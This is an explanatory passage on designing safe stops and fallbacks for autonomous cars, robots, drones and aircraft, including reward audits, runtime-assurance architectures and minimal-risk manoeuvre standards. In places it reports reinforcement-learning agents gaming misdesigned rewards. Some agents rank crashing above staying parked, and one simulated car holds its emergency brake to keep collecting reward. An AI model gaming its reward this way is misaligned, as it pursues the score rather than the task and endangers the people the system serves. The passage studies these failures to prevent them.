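A simulated driving agent can make the opposite mistake if its designer sets the penalty for a crash too low. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked how published reward functions rank a crash against not driving at all. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected autonomous-driving venues. They chose ten for close study and, because only one described its task fully, wrote to the authors for the missing details. Collisions appeared impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine reward functions to compare.

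For each of nine reward functions, Knox and colleagues estimated the undiscounted return of three trips: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked, though anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it out to a certain crash.

The paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, uses a reward function that adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 for complete collision damage. On a 1-kilometre route, the total reward is 1,003 for a successful trip, 501 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked. The agent still has a reason to avoid crashing, but almost entirely because a crash ends the episode and it loses the reward for the rest of the route.

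The other two reward functions ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. They looked for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

One of the two comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues about crossing junctions. A car loses 0.01 for every fifth of a second, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Crossing takes about 4 seconds, so a success returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and a crash halfway returns −10.1. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit loses 1. Solving for p gives

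p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.83

or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each successful crossing covers about 20 metres and each crash half that, so the car drives roughly 0.11 kilometres per collision. At any longer distance between collisions, driving has a higher return than waiting.

The strictest of the nine reward functions allowed about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimated that legally drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 in the United States crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

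The comparison with human drivers is rough. The human figures cover only collisions reported to police, while a simulator may count every contact. Knox and colleagues also had to assume a route length for several papers, and one of the nine tasks was a racing game. But these problems can't easily explain a 2,000-fold gap.

For the junction task to require 2,000 kilometres per collision, with everything else unchanged, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000. If the time limit were 60 seconds, as Isele and colleagues used for junctions with blocked views, waiting would lose 3 and the acceptable distance would fall to about 50 metres per collision. The time limit, which researchers usually choose to keep training short, can therefore make a driving agent more reckless.

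One practical argument for low collision penalties is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Designers often do neither. All eight research teams that described their process had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

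The audit's safe alternative is a parked car, for which S is close to zero. The audit therefore tests the decision to set out, and gives little evidence about whether the rewards reflect the cost of stopping on the way. Knox and colleagues discuss a related problem with rewarding progress. If the reward is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though passengers would much prefer the second. The paper suggests expressing all the outcomes of a trip in money, including the risk of death, for which the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. That would give designers a common unit for H and S, though they would still need to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

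Later work has mostly repeated the warning without redoing the audit. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the simplest safety reward is still a fixed penalty for any collision, whether the car bumps another car at low speed or hits a pedestrian at high speed. They also called for a framework to validate reward functions.

Some recent reward functions would probably do badly in Knox and colleagues' test. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arriving and −50 for a collision. If staying parked is worth 0, driving has the higher expected reward as long as fewer than two in three trips end in a crash. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so driving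 has the higher expected reward up to a crash rate of about 62%. These calculations leave out the rewards both papers give at every step, which could change the figures. In the simulator where cars vanish at their goals, a collision subtracts 0.75 and the car can carry on, so a car that hits another and then arrives still scores 0.25 more than one that never moved.

A low collision penalty is sometimes deliberate. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) draws each simulated driver's penalty at random, so that some drivers largely ignore collisions and the others learn to deal with those drivers. This helps create varied traffic, but a low penalty would be a poor choice for a car that carries passengers.

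As in the pit task, a penalty for waiting can give an agent an incentive to crash. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road, and the reward function deducts 0.5 for each minute of waiting and 10 for a crash. Waiting more than 20 minutes then brings a larger penalty than driving into the obstacle. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive by ending an episode without a penalty when time runs out. They also penalised the agent for getting dangerously close to other vehicles, so that it would learn about risk before it collided. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, their reward function reduced collision rates by 21% on average compared with other reward functions.

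### Standing still because every move looks risky

An agent can also stop too readily and never start again. In 2010, Trautman and Krause called this the *freezing robot problem*. A robot crossing a busy hall predicts where the people around it will go and looks for a path that avoids them all. *L2B* (2020) explains that above a certain level of crowding, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless detours.

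One cause is that predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach. Suppose two people are 3 metres apart, and the region where each might be widens by 0.5 metres per second on every side. The predicted gap between them shrinks by 1 metre per second, so after 2.4 seconds it is too narrow for a robot 0.6 metres wide. If the robot needs 4 seconds to reach the gap, its planner finds no safe path, even if both people stand still.

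*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot whose planner has no model of cooperation could freeze even if it knew everyone's future path exactly. People in a crowd make room for one another, so a gap may open only when the robot moves towards it. A planner that treats their paths as fixed will wait for a gap that never comes. The paper concludes that the robot needs to model how it and the people nearby avoid collisions together. But a robot that expects people to step aside may run into someone who is looking at a phone.

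*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) tries to keep robots out of situations where they would freeze. It predicts pedestrians' movements, marks out a zone where the robot could get stuck or be in the way, and steers the robot around it, turning gently enough to keep the people nearby in view of its sensors. In simulations and indoor tests with real robots, freezing fell by more than 80% in challenging scenarios. The method works only if the robot has somewhere else to go, which it may not in a narrow corridor. The robot in *L2B* instead learns when to ask the people ahead to clear a path. This saves the robot time but inconveniences pedestrians, who may object if every delivery robot does it.

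A robot can freeze in an empty street if its rewards favour standing still. In *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors* (2022), a simulated car earned a reward at every step for keeping the danger in the scene low. It learned to hold the emergency brake because it kept collecting the reward while stationary. Adding a reward for progress along the route encourages such a car to move. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues avoided giving progress the lowest weight in their 2025 reward function because the agent might then learn to remain stationary.

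*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises false stops directly. Its simulated car earns a moderate reward for a correct stop, such as at a red light, and loses an equal amount for an unnecessary one. This is easy in a simulator because the designer knows which stops were necessary, whereas on a real road nobody may ever find out what would have happened if the car had continued.

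Even a robot with the right value of c can freeze if it considers only one moment at a time. Suppose that pushing through a crowd has an expected loss of 2, and that waiting adds a loss of 0.5 per minute. Waiting one more second adds less than 0.01, so the robot waits, then faces the same choice again. After 20 minutes it has lost 10 and still has to cross. Waiting was the right decision only if the crowd was likely to clear within 4 minutes. The robot has to estimate T for the whole wait before it can tell whether standing still is better than pushing through. If it can call an attendant who arrives within 2 minutes, the loss from waiting is at most 1 plus the attendant's time.

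## Keeping a safe fallback within reach

An agent can decide to stop at the right moment and still be unable to, because its ability to stop depends on its speed, position and remaining energy, which its earlier actions have largely determined. It therefore has to preserve that ability during normal operation, usually by giving up some speed or range.

### Stopping within the visible distance

A car that moves at speed v, reacts after t seconds and then brakes at a constant rate a has a stopping distance of

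d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres to stop. If it can see only 80 metres ahead, it can't stop for a stationary object that appears at the edge of its view, and would hit it at about 11 m/s. To stop within 80 metres, the car can travel at no more than about 28 m/s, the speed at which 0.5v + v²/12 = 80.

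Driving at 28 m/s instead of 30 adds a little over 20 seconds to every 10-kilometre trip, whether or not anything is on the road. If rain halves the braking rate to 3 m/s², the limit falls to about 20 m/s. On a dry single-track lane, an oncoming car needs room to stop as well, so each car has only 40 of the 80 metres and should stay below about 19 m/s.

A car's safe speed depends on the distance to the nearest place from which something could enter its path. Its camera may have a clear view 200 metres down a street while a parked van hides a child 15 metres ahead. To stop within 15 metres, the car must not exceed about 11 m/s.

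### Inevitable collisions and invariant sets

The roboticists Fraichard and Asama introduced the term *inevitable collision state* for a state in which a collision will follow whatever the machine does next. A car at 30 m/s with a wall across the road 70 metres ahead is in such a state, because braking alone takes 75 metres. The car is undamaged, so a runtime monitor that checks only for faults would not detect the problem.

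*Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) restates the definition for paths. A state is an inevitable collision state if every path the vehicle could fly from it eventually passes through a forbidden state. A single collision-free path rules this out, so the car is not in an inevitable collision state if it can steer through a gap in the wall.

Instead of stopping, an aircraft that cannot hover can stay safe forever by repeating a path, such as a circle clear of the terrain, which the paper calls a safe periodic set. At 15 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, an aircraft turns with a radius of about 40 metres, so it cannot turn around in a valley less than 80 metres wide. If the valley ends in a cliff too high to climb, an aircraft that enters it will crash, although the crash may be minutes away.

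Nobody can predict far ahead how people in a crowd will move. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) therefore considers only collisions within a set time and aims for *passive safety*, meaning the robot comes to a full stop before any collision could happen. A pedestrian may still walk into the stationary robot. That is a minor problem for a slow delivery robot, but if a car stops on a motorway, a lorry could hit it and kill its passengers even though the car is passively safe.

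A set of states is *invariant* under a controller if the controller keeps the machine in the set whenever it starts there. If the set also contains no forbidden states, the machine is safe for as long as the controller works. For a braking car, one such set contains every state in which the car can stop within the clear road ahead. A car that starts braking at about 28 m/s with 66 metres clear has just enough room to stop. When it has slowed to 20 m/s, it needs 33 metres and has 33 left, so it is still in the set.

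For the car, a single inequality defines the set. More complicated machines usually require numerical computation, and the amount of it grows quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for position and speed, but a trillion for a machine with six variables. Engineers therefore often settle for a smaller set that they can compute.

### A simple controller in reserve

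Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, questioned the belief that building several different versions of software makes it more robust. His alternative, now known as the *Simplex architecture*, uses a complex controller for normal work and keeps a simple one on standby. A decision module chooses which of them controls the machine. Engineers verify the simple controller and the decision module in advance. As *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains, the machine stays under proper control even if the complex controller has bugs, which makes the design attractive for controllers that use machine learning.

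*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes how this works on a drone. Both controllers continuously receive the sensor data and compute their own commands, so the decision module can switch to the simple one at any time.

The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies all the safety limits, and *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on. The recoverable states form an invariant set. A car heading for a wall 10 metres away at 28 m/s is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but not in a recoverable one because it can no longer avoid the wall.

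Even a switch at the edge of the recoverable set can come too late. Suppose the complex controller is driving a car at 28 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 80 metres away. Stopping takes 79.3 metres, so the state is recoverable, and a decision module that checks only the present state leaves the complex controller in charge. The complex controller then accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next check, a tenth of a second later. The obstacle is now 77.2 metres away and stopping takes 80.9 metres. The simple controller takes over and brakes perfectly, but the car still hits the obstacle at nearly 7 m/s.

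A common remedy is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin that covers the most the machine's state can change in one time step, and to switch to the fallback as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set. In this example, the margin is about 4.4 metres. With one check per second it would be about 46 metres, so frequent checks let the complex controller use much more of the road.

The decision module can also hand control back, as it does in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) once the machine is safe and stable again. If it switched back as soon as the car re-entered the smaller set, the two controllers might alternate several times a second.

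The machine is guaranteed never to enter an inadmissible state, however badly the complex controller behaves, provided it starts in a recoverable state, its sensors are correct and its model of the world is accurate. Suppose a car's model assumes braking of 6 m/s², but a wet road allows only 4 m/s². At 28 m/s, with 80 metres to go, the decision module switches exactly when its model requires, and the car hits the obstacle at 16 m/s.

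Engineers disagree about how much of the system they need to verify. In Auto GCAS, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft, the backup is a preset manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one approach requires extensive verification of such a backup and the logic that triggers it, while another makes no assumptions about the backup's safety. Formal guarantees are possible with either approach.

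Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second approach. At each step, the decision module checks whether the complex controller's next command, followed by a sequence of backup commands, would keep the machine safe. If the check succeeds, the machine carries out the command and stores the sequence. If it fails, the machine falls back on the sequence it stored earlier. The backup controller can be an unverified neural network, because the machine uses only those of its commands that have passed the check.

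Mehmood and colleagues prove that this design is safe and apply it to coordinating several robots and to preventing collisions in groups of simulated F-16s. The neural networks flying the F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide. The checks still need an accurate model of the aircraft.

A more recent paper, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), compares ways of deriving the switching rule. Formulas prepared in advance need little computing power because they look only one control period ahead. However, they are only as reliable as the mathematical certificate behind them, and a restrictive certificate makes them switch to the backup too often. Methods that do more of the checking during operation avoid some of these unnecessary switches but need more computing time. If a black-box check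 runs out of time, the machine uses its stored commands. The paper concludes that any switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the states from which the backup can recover.

### Plans that end in a stop

Pek and Althoff apply a similar idea to driverless cars. Their method adds a verification layer to an ordinary planner and works in a repeated cycle:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds.
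2. The verification layer computes every place that other road users could occupy during that time if they obey the traffic rules.
3. It looks for a *fail-safe trajectory*, which branches off from the proposed one, avoids all those places and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill.
4. If it finds one in time, the car follows the proposed trajectory as far as the branching point and keeps the fail-safe trajectory in reserve. Otherwise, the car switches to the fail-safe trajectory it already has.

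If the car starts with a fail-safe trajectory, it always has one, because it accepts a new plan only together with a new fail-safe trajectory. A slow computer or a bad planner can make the car stop unnecessarily, but cannot leave it without a verified plan.

Suppose the car is following a van and both are travelling at 25 m/s. The van can brake at 8 m/s², and the car at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds. The car needs 64.6 metres to stop and the van needs 39.1, so the gap must be at least 25.5 metres. If the planner proposes closing the gap to 15 metres before overtaking, the verification layer accepts the plan only if it can find a free path into the next lane.

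The method guarantees that the car will not cause a collision as long as other road users obey the traffic rules and the car's sensors and model of its own movement are accurate enough. Pek, Althoff and colleagues tested it in 2020 on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even with a planner that took no account of other road users. But the recorded road users could not react to the car, so the test does not show how drivers would respond to its fallback manoeuvres.

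The method fails when another vehicle moves in a way the prediction didn't include. If the van hits an obstacle and stops instantly, the car has only 13 metres left for braking after its delay and hits the van at almost 22 m/s. Allowing for this would require a gap of 64.6 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into it. Planning for more possible movements makes the guarantee stronger but leaves the car less room to drive.

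Later work has tried to reduce this caution. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a planner that learns online which positions are reachable. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) uses probabilities instead of strict sets, and notes that this leaves a gap between the predictions and what other road users do. Earlier work tried to narrow the gap by replanning often, which helps only if the car can still stop or swerve when the new plan arrives.

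A guarantee that the car will not cause a collision also does not rule out all harm. A car that brakes correctly and stops in its lane meets the guarantee even if the driver behind runs into it. If the fail-safe trajectory may end at a standstill anywhere, the method ensures that the car can stop but ignores the consequences of stopping there.

### Learning how to recover

The designs so far need a model of the machine and a description of the states it must avoid. A robot that works from camera images may have neither. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), the robot learns which states are dangerous. The method trains one policy for the task and a separate *recovery policy* to bring the robot back to safety. The recovery policy only has to reach a nearby safe state, which is often easier than returning to the starting state, as the earlier two-policy method, *Leave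 no Trace*, requires.

Before the robot starts to practise, the researchers give it examples of violations that they produced on purpose, for instance by steering it into the nearest obstacle. From these, a neural network called a *safety critic* learns to estimate

Q = the average of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

where cₖ is 1 if the first violation happens k steps from now and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor used only for risk. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the critic's estimate for that action is above a threshold ε, the recovery policy acts instead. Both policies and the critic continue to learn during practice.

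The discount factor affects how early the recovery policy takes over. A violation that is certain to happen in k steps has a Q of γᵏ. With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the estimate exceeds the threshold only when the violation is 10 or fewer steps away. If the robot needs 15 steps to stop, the recovery policy takes over too late, even though the critic's estimate is exact. With γ = 0.95, it would take over up to 44 steps before the violation.

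When the recovery policy overrides an action, the learning algorithm records the action that the task policy proposed, along with the result of the recovery. The task policy learns from this that its dangerous proposals don't advance the task. Without this step, the robot rarely completed its task. In the off-switch experiment with Rainbow, the researchers instead recorded the move that happened, because they wanted the agent to ignore interruptions rather than learn from them.

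Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five other safe-learning methods on six simulated tasks, including navigating mazes and pulling a block out from among others without toppling any. They scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations during training, after adding 1 to each count. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. They also tested it on a da Vinci surgical robot, which used an overhead camera to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. Recovery RL scored about three times higher there, but each method had only three training runs.

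Performance fell sharply without the examples of violations, although in the block task 1,000 recorded steps were enough to do well. In the two block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the robot's movements clearly beat the other methods, while one without such a model did much worse. The researchers suspect that planning ahead compensates for errors in the critic.

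Recovery RL offers no formal guarantee. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened, so the critic had detected the risk but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the robot could call a person at that point instead. A person could help with a slow robot arm, but would rarely be quick enough for a car or an aircraft.

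### Robots that fall when the power goes off

In a factory, the safe state is often a machine without power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the power:

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Robot arm | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Brakes clamp the joints | Falls |
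| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | Slows under control, then brakes clamp the joints | Can kneel or sit down before losing power |
| 2 | On during the stop and afterwards | Holds its position with its motors | Stands, with its balance control running |

The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. For most machines, category 0 is simple and reliable because it needs no working software. A legged robot needs its motors to hold it up, so a category 0 stop makes its joints give way. A robot that weighs 60 kilograms, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, has about 530 joules of potential energy, and a fall releases most of it near the person who pressed the button.

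Brakes on the joints would keep the legs from folding but would not prevent the fall. A body stays upright without active control only while its centre of mass is above the area between its feet, and a walking robot's centre of mass is outside this area for part of each stride. If its joints lock at that moment, it tips over like a statue. To stop, it has to take another step. In the simplest model of walking, the robot must put its foot down ahead of its centre of mass by a distance of

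x = v√(h/g)

where v is its speed, h the height of its centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s and a height of 0.9 metres, this is about 0.3 metres. If that spot is the edge of a staircase, the robot can't stop in a single step.

A category 1 stop keeps the robot from falling but takes longer. If the robot's arm is pressing someone against a wall, two seconds of controlled kneeling may be worse than an immediate fall, and the kneeling itself may increase the pressure. A robot with only one kind of emergency stop will handle some situations badly.

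Existing standards leave a gap for mobile factory robots that balance actively. According to BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply in factories. ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1 to fill the gap. The draft covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. These include robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels.

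The project won approval in May 2025, and ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a record from Serbia's standards institute, shows a working draft that June. By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting its members on a committee draft, which is still an early stage. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and aim to publish the standard around May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told a humanoid robot conference that the standard has to address the risk of a robot falling when it loses power. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt the finished standard.

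Until then, makers of such robots have no ISO standard written for their machines. The finished standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover robots in homes. A planned second part will cover integrating the robots into particular uses.

### A drone's ladder of fallbacks

A multirotor drone stays up only while its motors run, so it cannot rest in the air. It can hover for a while, but hovering drains the battery that it needs to get home. Its fallbacks therefore form a ladder, and the drone moves down it as it loses abilities. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, lists them in order of severity. The main ones, with the intermediate "descend", are as follows:

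| Fallback | What the drone does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hovers where it is | A position estimate and battery power |
| Return | Flies back to its home position | A global position, a known home and enough energy for the trip |
| Land | Lands where it is | A local position estimate and clear ground below |
| Descend | Comes down without controlling where it drifts | Working motors and balance control |
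| Disarm or terminate | Stops the motors or sets all outputs to preset values | No navigation, though a parachute helps |

For most problems, the drone first holds for a few seconds so the operator can take over. If several fallbacks are triggered together, the autopilot chooses the most severe. When an autonomous drone loses its position estimate, the autopilot tries to return, then land, and finally descend, depending on what it can still measure. A loss of satellite positioning may therefore trigger a fallback while making the best one unavailable.

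The battery limits how long a drone can wait before returning home. The autopilot can compare the remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, including climbing and landing, plus a safety margin. A drone that is 3 kilometres away, flies at 10 m/s and needs 60 seconds for the climb and landing would take 360 seconds to return. With 400 seconds of battery left, it could hold its position for only 40 seconds, even without a margin. Once this return has started, the autopilot does not cancel it if the estimate improves.

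This protection can be missing without any warning. If nobody has entered the battery's capacity and the battery doesn't report its remaining time, the autopilot has no estimate to compare, so it never starts a return for that reason. The drone then has only the fixed battery levels, which don't change with distance, so a level that leaves ample time for a drone above its operator may leave too little for one 3 kilometres away.

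A *geofence*, a virtual boundary around the permitted area, has the same timing problem as the braking car. An ordinary fence triggers a fallback only after the drone has crossed it. A development version of PX4 adds an inner fence, and the manual recommends setting it at least v²/(2a) inside the outer one, where v is the drone's speed and a is its deceleration. For a drone flying at 12 m/s that can slow at 3 m/s², the minimum gap is 24 metres. The manual advises adding more for tailwinds, uncertain position and delays.

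A fixed-wing drone needs a different sequence of fallbacks because it cannot hover. It holds by circling, so its inner fence needs a margin of at least the circle's radius. If it loses its position estimate completely, it circles at a constant bank angle for a set time before it descends.

A drone's last fallback is to end the flight, even if that destroys the aircraft. With ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, the operator of a fixed-wing drone can set the value 42, which makes the aircraft crash immediately when the system terminates the flight. This can be the right choice if the alternative is to fly on towards a town. For a hybrid that can also hover, the value 43 makes it land vertically instead. With any other value, the system only displays a message that the flight should be terminated, so a typing error could disable the last fallback.

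### An aircraft that lands itself

An aircraft with passengers cannot use the lowest level of fallback, so if its pilot collapses, something has to fly it to a runway. Garmin's Autoland, certified in May 2020, does this for small aircraft. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts automatically if the pilot does not touch the controls for some time or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces itself by radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

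Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, as Thurber reports in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency systems started automatically and selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. One of the aircraft's radio messages announced a landing in 19 minutes. The aircraft flew a wide circle and landed safely, and a crew flew it home the next day.

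The radio messages also reported "pilot incapacitation", which was wrong. Both pilots were conscious, and according to the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, they chose to leave the system on. They were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The operator also said the emergency system is all-or-nothing, so the pilots could not leave some tasks to it and take over the rest. They monitored the landing and were ready to intervene.

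This was a real emergency, but not the kind Autoland was mainly built for, because two able pilots were watching throughout. In October, Daleo (2026) reported in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that this was still the only recorded activation outside tests. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, so trust in the system has to come mostly from testing and certification.

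The landing also depended on people outside the aircraft. A controller cleared the aircraft to land on any runway and told another pilot that the airport was closed. The fallback worked partly because the radio messages gave the controller time to do this, much as a red railway signal works because the drivers of other trains respond to it.

### Sensors, energy and time

In all these machines, the fallback is itself a control task. The car needs brakes, a clear stretch of road and several seconds. The legged robot needs power and a place for its next step, the drone needs enough battery to reach home, and the King Air needed working engines and navigation for at least 19 minutes. A designer has to reserve these resources in advance and make sure that the fault that triggers the fallback does not also take them away. For example, if the main and backup controllers use the same camera, mud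 on the lens can impair both.

Losing a fallback can be a reason to stop even when the task is going well. If a car's backup power supply fails, the car still drives normally, but a second fault could leave it without brakes or steering. It should usually stop while its main supply still works. A monitor that checks only whether the car is driving safely would let it continue.

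## The minimal-risk manoeuvre in driverless vehicles

A driverless car whose brakes, steering and backup power still work has to use them to reach a good place to stop. The drivers around it don't know that anything is wrong, and the car often has to choose between stopping at once in its lane and continuing to the roadside.

### From fault to standstill

Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger in the middle lane of a motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when its main power supply fails. A backup supply takes over, with enough energy for 60 seconds of driving. A monitor confirms the fault within a fraction of a second, and the automated driving system (ADS) checks what still works.

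A car travelling at 25 m/s in a middle lane has 60 seconds of reserve power. If it brakes in its lane at 4 m/s², it stops after about 6 seconds and 78 metres, with traffic passing on both sides. To reach the shoulder, it has to cross the slow lane first, which could easily take 20 seconds or more. If it keeps 10 seconds of power for braking, it has 50 seconds to find a gap, during which it travels 1,250 metres. In a queue moving at 2 m/s, it travels only 100 metres in that time. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, describes how stop-and-go traffic may keep a car from the roadside until its reserve power runs out. The car therefore has to stop in its lane while it still has enough power to brake.

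The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also requires the car to warn its passengers and other road users, for example with hazard lights. Hazard lights and indicators normally share the same lamps, so a car cannot flash both sides while showing which way it is turning. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. It deals with this problem by requiring hazard lights from the start of the manoeuvre and indicators alone during a lane change.

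Both regulations require the car to aim for braking of no more than 4 m/s², about half of what a car can manage on a dry road. Suppose a driver is 25 metres behind the taxi, travelling at the same speed, and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both vehicles brake at 8 m/s², the driver hits the taxi at a relative speed of 12 m/s. If the taxi brakes at 4 m/s² and the driver at 8 m/s², the gap never falls below 16 metres.

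The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends holding the stopped taxi in place with a method that works even if the vehicle loses power, such as a parking brake that stays locked. The taxi then reports to its operator, who can talk to the passenger and send help. Under the European Commission's rules, the taxi must also record the start of the manoeuvre and the moment it reached a minimal risk condition (MRC), with the position, the reason and the time to within a second.

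ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of the standard ISO 23793, describes a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) as a way to stop as safely as possible. This may not be the quickest way to stop, so an MRM is different from emergency braking. Collision avoidance keeps running during the manoeuvre, so the taxi would still brake hard for a vehicle that cut in. The manoeuvre may break traffic rules, for instance by ending in a lane where stopping is illegal. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the ADS cannot return to normal driving automatically. A short wait for conditions to improve does not count as an MRM if the car can still perform its driving task.

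### Three ways to stop

ISO divides these manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. The lane stops are the *straight stop* (type 1) and the *in-lane stop* (type 2). The main differences are as follows:

| Manoeuvre | What the car does | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes without steering along the lane | Brakes, and enough stability to keep the car straight |
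| In-lane stop | Brakes while following its lane | Brakes, steering and a way to locate the lane |
| Road-shoulder stop | Leaves its lane and stops on the shoulder | All of these, sensors covering the sides and rear, and usually the motor |

The straight stop needs the least equipment, but it works badly on bends. Suppose the taxi is on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, which is gentle for a motorway, and has 0.85 metres of space on each side. If it brakes in a straight line, it crosses the lane marking after about 41 metres and stops some 3 metres off its course, mostly in the next lane. At 10 m/s it would stop within 13 metres and drift by less than 10 centimetres. A straight stop therefore suits a slow shuttle much better than a car on a motorway.

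ISO's definition of a lane boundary allows a car making an in-lane stop to locate its lane from a digital map, magnetic markers or crash barriers, as well as from painted lines. These alternatives help if snow has covered the paint or the fault has disabled a camera.

Part 1 of the standard sets requirements and test procedures only for the two types of lane stop. ISO has been working on a second part for the road-shoulder stop, which is the hardest of the three to specify because it involves other lanes and the vehicles in them. ISO left out the decision to begin a manoeuvre because there are too many possible causes and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them.

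### Choosing between the lane and the shoulder

The standard requires the ADS to choose the type of manoeuvre that best suits the state of the vehicle and the traffic, and allows it to switch types during the manoeuvre. It gives principles for this choice but no formula. The earlier example's formula for the loss from a stop, S = cT + R, can serve as a rough guide.

In that example, a 20-minute stop does harm of 10 in a live lane and 1 on the shoulder, so reaching the shoulder avoids harm of 9. If a collision on the way would do harm of 1,000, the car should try for the shoulder only if the manoeuvre raises the probability of a collision by less than 0.9 percentage points. With all its sensors working, the car can probably meet that limit. If it has lost its rear sensors, it may not, in which case it should stop in the lane. If help arrives sooner and the stop lasts only 4 minutes, reaching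 the shoulder avoids harm of 1.8, and the limit falls to 0.18 percentage points.

A paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium sorts the outcomes of a minimal-risk manoeuvre into "park vehicle" and "stop-in-path". Parking is preferred if the car can still steer, brake, propel itself and detect its surroundings. Stopping in the path may be better, or the only possibility, in cases such as a broken axle, redundant sensors that contradict one another, a flooded road, a cyberattack with no known countermeasure, or an insect swarm that blinds several sensors at once. The paper concludes that a vehicle should be able to make a controlled stop at every moment, including while it is trying to park.

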